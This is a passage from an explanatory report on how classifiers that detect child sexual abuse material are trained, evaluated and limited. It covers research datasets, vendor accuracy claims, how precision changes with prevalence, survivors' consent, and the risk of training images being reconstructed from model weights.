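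For *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (2024), Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut worked with NASK-Dyżurnet, a Polish public agency that receives reports of illegal material. The agency's experts had labelled 19,266 images. The researchers could preview the legal images, but for the rest they ran models on an isolated server and saw only aggregate results.

The best model correctly classified 90.17% of the test images as sexually explicit or not. Labeling every image explicit would have scored about 64%. The 90.17% figure doesn't measure accuracy at detecting CSAM, because a full system would also have to estimate age.

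Because the researchers couldn't look at the illegal images that the model got wrong, they ran it on ordinary photographs and found false alarms for people with food near their mouths and for scenes with a bed. The best model had also trained on ordinary photographs and adult pornography, but adding adult pornography alone worsened the results on the agency's images. This suggests that adult pornography is a poor substitute for CSAM, although other differences between the datasets could explain the drop.

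Police sometimes work with a single research group. Spanish police gave one group 5,000 abuse images, but *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024) notes that the dataset isn't available for general use.

### Classifiers from Thorn, Google and OpenAI

Hash matching finds only known images, so platforms also use classifiers that estimate whether a new image is CSAM. No independent accuracy test of the three classifiers in the table appears to be public.

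| Classifier | Training data | Who can use it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn's Safer | Confirmed CSAM, according to Thorn | Platforms and police that apply | Press claim of 99% precision |
| Google's Content Safety API | Unclear | Organisations that Google approves | Unclear |
| OpenAI's CSAM Image Classifier | Unclear | Organisations that OpenAI approves | Unclear |

Thorn trained its classifier on confirmed CSAM provided by partners including NCMEC, according to its *Introducing Safer Predict*. The classifier sorts images into CSAM, pornography and benign, according to *CSAM Detection*, a product page from Hive, which also offers the classifier to customers. The claim of 99% precision comes from a news headline, *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with ‘99% precision’*, and no independent test supports it. That precision would mean that 99 of every 100 flagged files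 are illegal.

Thorn's *Expert-backed solutions for CSE text and CSAM detection* explains that customers choose the product's precision level. A stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but misses more illegal images, so a single figure can't describe the product's accuracy.

Google's Content Safety API ranks images and videos for human review by how likely they are to be CSAM, according to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*. When Google launched the tool in 2018, it said that a reviewer could find and act on 700% more CSAM in the same time. Only Google has reported this figure, which measures reviewers' speed rather than the classifier's accuracy.

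OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model. Approved organisations instead send images to a separate classifier, which returns scores and a flag (OpenAI's *Moderations* lists the format). OpenAI also tells developers never to submit known CSAM. This rule is sensible, but it makes it hard for customers to measure how much CSAM the classifier misses, because that test needs images already known to be illegal.

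### Why a precision figure doesn't carry over

As with hash matching, precision depends partly on how common illegal images are. Recall is the share of illegal images that a classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of lawful images that it wrongly flags. If prevalence is the share of all images that are illegal, then:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

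Suppose a classifier has 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and a platform receives 100 million images, of which one in 100,000 is illegal. The classifier catches 990 of the 1,000 illegal images. It also flags 99,999 of the 99,999,000 lawful ones, so only about 1% of the images it flags are illegal.

The next table shows the same classifier at other levels of prevalence.

| Share of images that are illegal | Precision |
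|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |

A vendor could therefore report 99.9% precision on a test set that was half CSAM, while a customer could get 1% precision from the same software. Reaching 99% precision with the same recall when one image in 100,000 is illegal would require a false-positive rate of about one in ten million. The false-positive rate also varies between services and is likely to be higher on a site that hosts adult pornography.

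A classifier with 1% precision can still be useful. In the example, reviewers would find one illegal image in about every 102 they checked, compared with one in 100,000 without the classifier. But if every image came from a different user, a company that reported every flagged user to the police without checking the images would accuse about 100 innocent people for each correct report. OpenAI's guidance recommends human review of high-confidence or severe cases.

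Thorn's own figures suggest that customers use Safer with a much lower false-positive rate than the 0.1% in the example. According to Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026), customers processed 415.4 billion files in 2025, and the classifiers flagged about 3.84 million. If the classifiers checked every file, their false-positive rate was at most about one in 108,000. A 0.1% rate would have produced more than 400 million false alarms. But some customers may have used only hash matching, and Thorn's figures don't include how many flagged files were confirmed as CSAM.

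Individual successes, even important ones, don't answer that question either. Thorn's *Technical Innovation* (2025) describes one classifier hit on the photo site Flickr that led to 2,000 previously unknown abuse images and the rescue of a child.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't reproduce results on images they aren't allowed to hold. *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ballin, Humphries and colleagues, 2025) found that most company claims about such tools are neither independently verified nor clearly explained, even though policymakers often rely on them.

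Developers can measure a classifier's speed and false alarms without illegal images. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* presents a tool tested this way on lawful datasets. Independent testers could do the same for a commercial classifier if the vendor allowed it. They would need to run about 30 million lawful images without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below one in ten million. Measuring recall, the share of illegal images the classifier detects, would still require a police force or hotline.

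Rolan and colleagues suggest that a later version of the Data Airlock could test companies' private models on the same restricted images. That would give outsiders comparable scores without revealing the images or the models, and would partly make up for the lack of a public benchmark. Kale and colleagues also want vetted institutions to evaluate AI models for CSAM, but warn that this would need careful controls to prevent leaks and misuse.

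Even a fair comparison would reflect the choices of the few bodies that hold the images. In the Polish dataset, about 45% of the people marked in images were girls and 3% were boys, so a model could do badly on images of boys and still have a high average score. One category, for abuse in the presence of a minor, had fewer than 50 images. Gutfeter and colleagues spread the available examples across their tests by age and sex, but this can't make up for images the agency never received.

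Definitions differ too. The Polish researchers didn't count visible breasts as sexually explicit, while RCPD's abuse label covers only children aged 13 or under. Shared labels would make results easier to compare. Thorn has based some of its newer labels on a classification scheme from INHOPE (an international network of hotlines) and its partners.

### Survivors' consent

People shown in abuse images have generally had no say in whether police or companies use the images to train classifiers. In a review, Ballin and colleagues found almost no research on what survivors think about such uses. Gregory Rolan, who helped build the Data Airlock, co-wrote the review.

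Survivors in the available research described lasting anxiety about not knowing who had seen their images or might see them. Operators can reply that their systems reduce this harm, because researchers never see the images and a good classifier lets fewer officers look at new ones. This is a strong answer to the fear of being seen, but it may not satisfy someone who objects to any further use of the images, even if only a computer processes them.

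Some survivors might agree if asked. A lawyer quoted in the review said several clients would have welcomed police use of their images to track down abusers, and that being consulted would give victims "a sense of control". Those comments were about investigations, though, so they might feel differently about a company's product.

Ballin and colleagues suggest formal ways for survivors to record their preferences. US victims can already choose to be told when their images are evidence in a conviction, and a similar register could cover classifier training. Such a register would leave out victims whom police have never identified. It would also be difficult to honor a survivor's later withdrawal of permission, because deleting an image doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

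Adults can consent more easily to the use of ordinary pictures. The Australian Federal Police and Monash University asked adults to donate photographs of themselves as children, aiming for at least 100,000 images in six months (iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse*). These pictures can help a model learn to recognise children, but they contain no examples of abuse for it to learn from.

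### Traces of images in a trained model

Rolan and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model's weights, or from the confidence scores it returns to many carefully chosen queries. Recovering a clear image is probably harder from a classifier than from an image generator, because a classifier isn't built to produce images. Even so, a survivor could be harmed if someone worked out that a particular image was in the training data.

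Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, returning only a verdict, or adding random noise during training so that no single image has much influence. Commercial services use only some of these protections. Hive runs Thorn's classifier on its own servers but returns a confidence score for each label, not just a verdict. Before scoring an upload, Hive converts it into an embedding and deletes the original, which protects the images customers submit but not those used in training. Thorn lets customers run the software on their own computers, where an attacker might have more opportunity to study the model.

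Another option is to keep illegal images out of the weights, as Coelho and colleagues did with their room-recognition model. But that model needs its labelled police examples, or numbers computed from them, each time it runs, so anyone who received a working copy would also receive some information about those examples.
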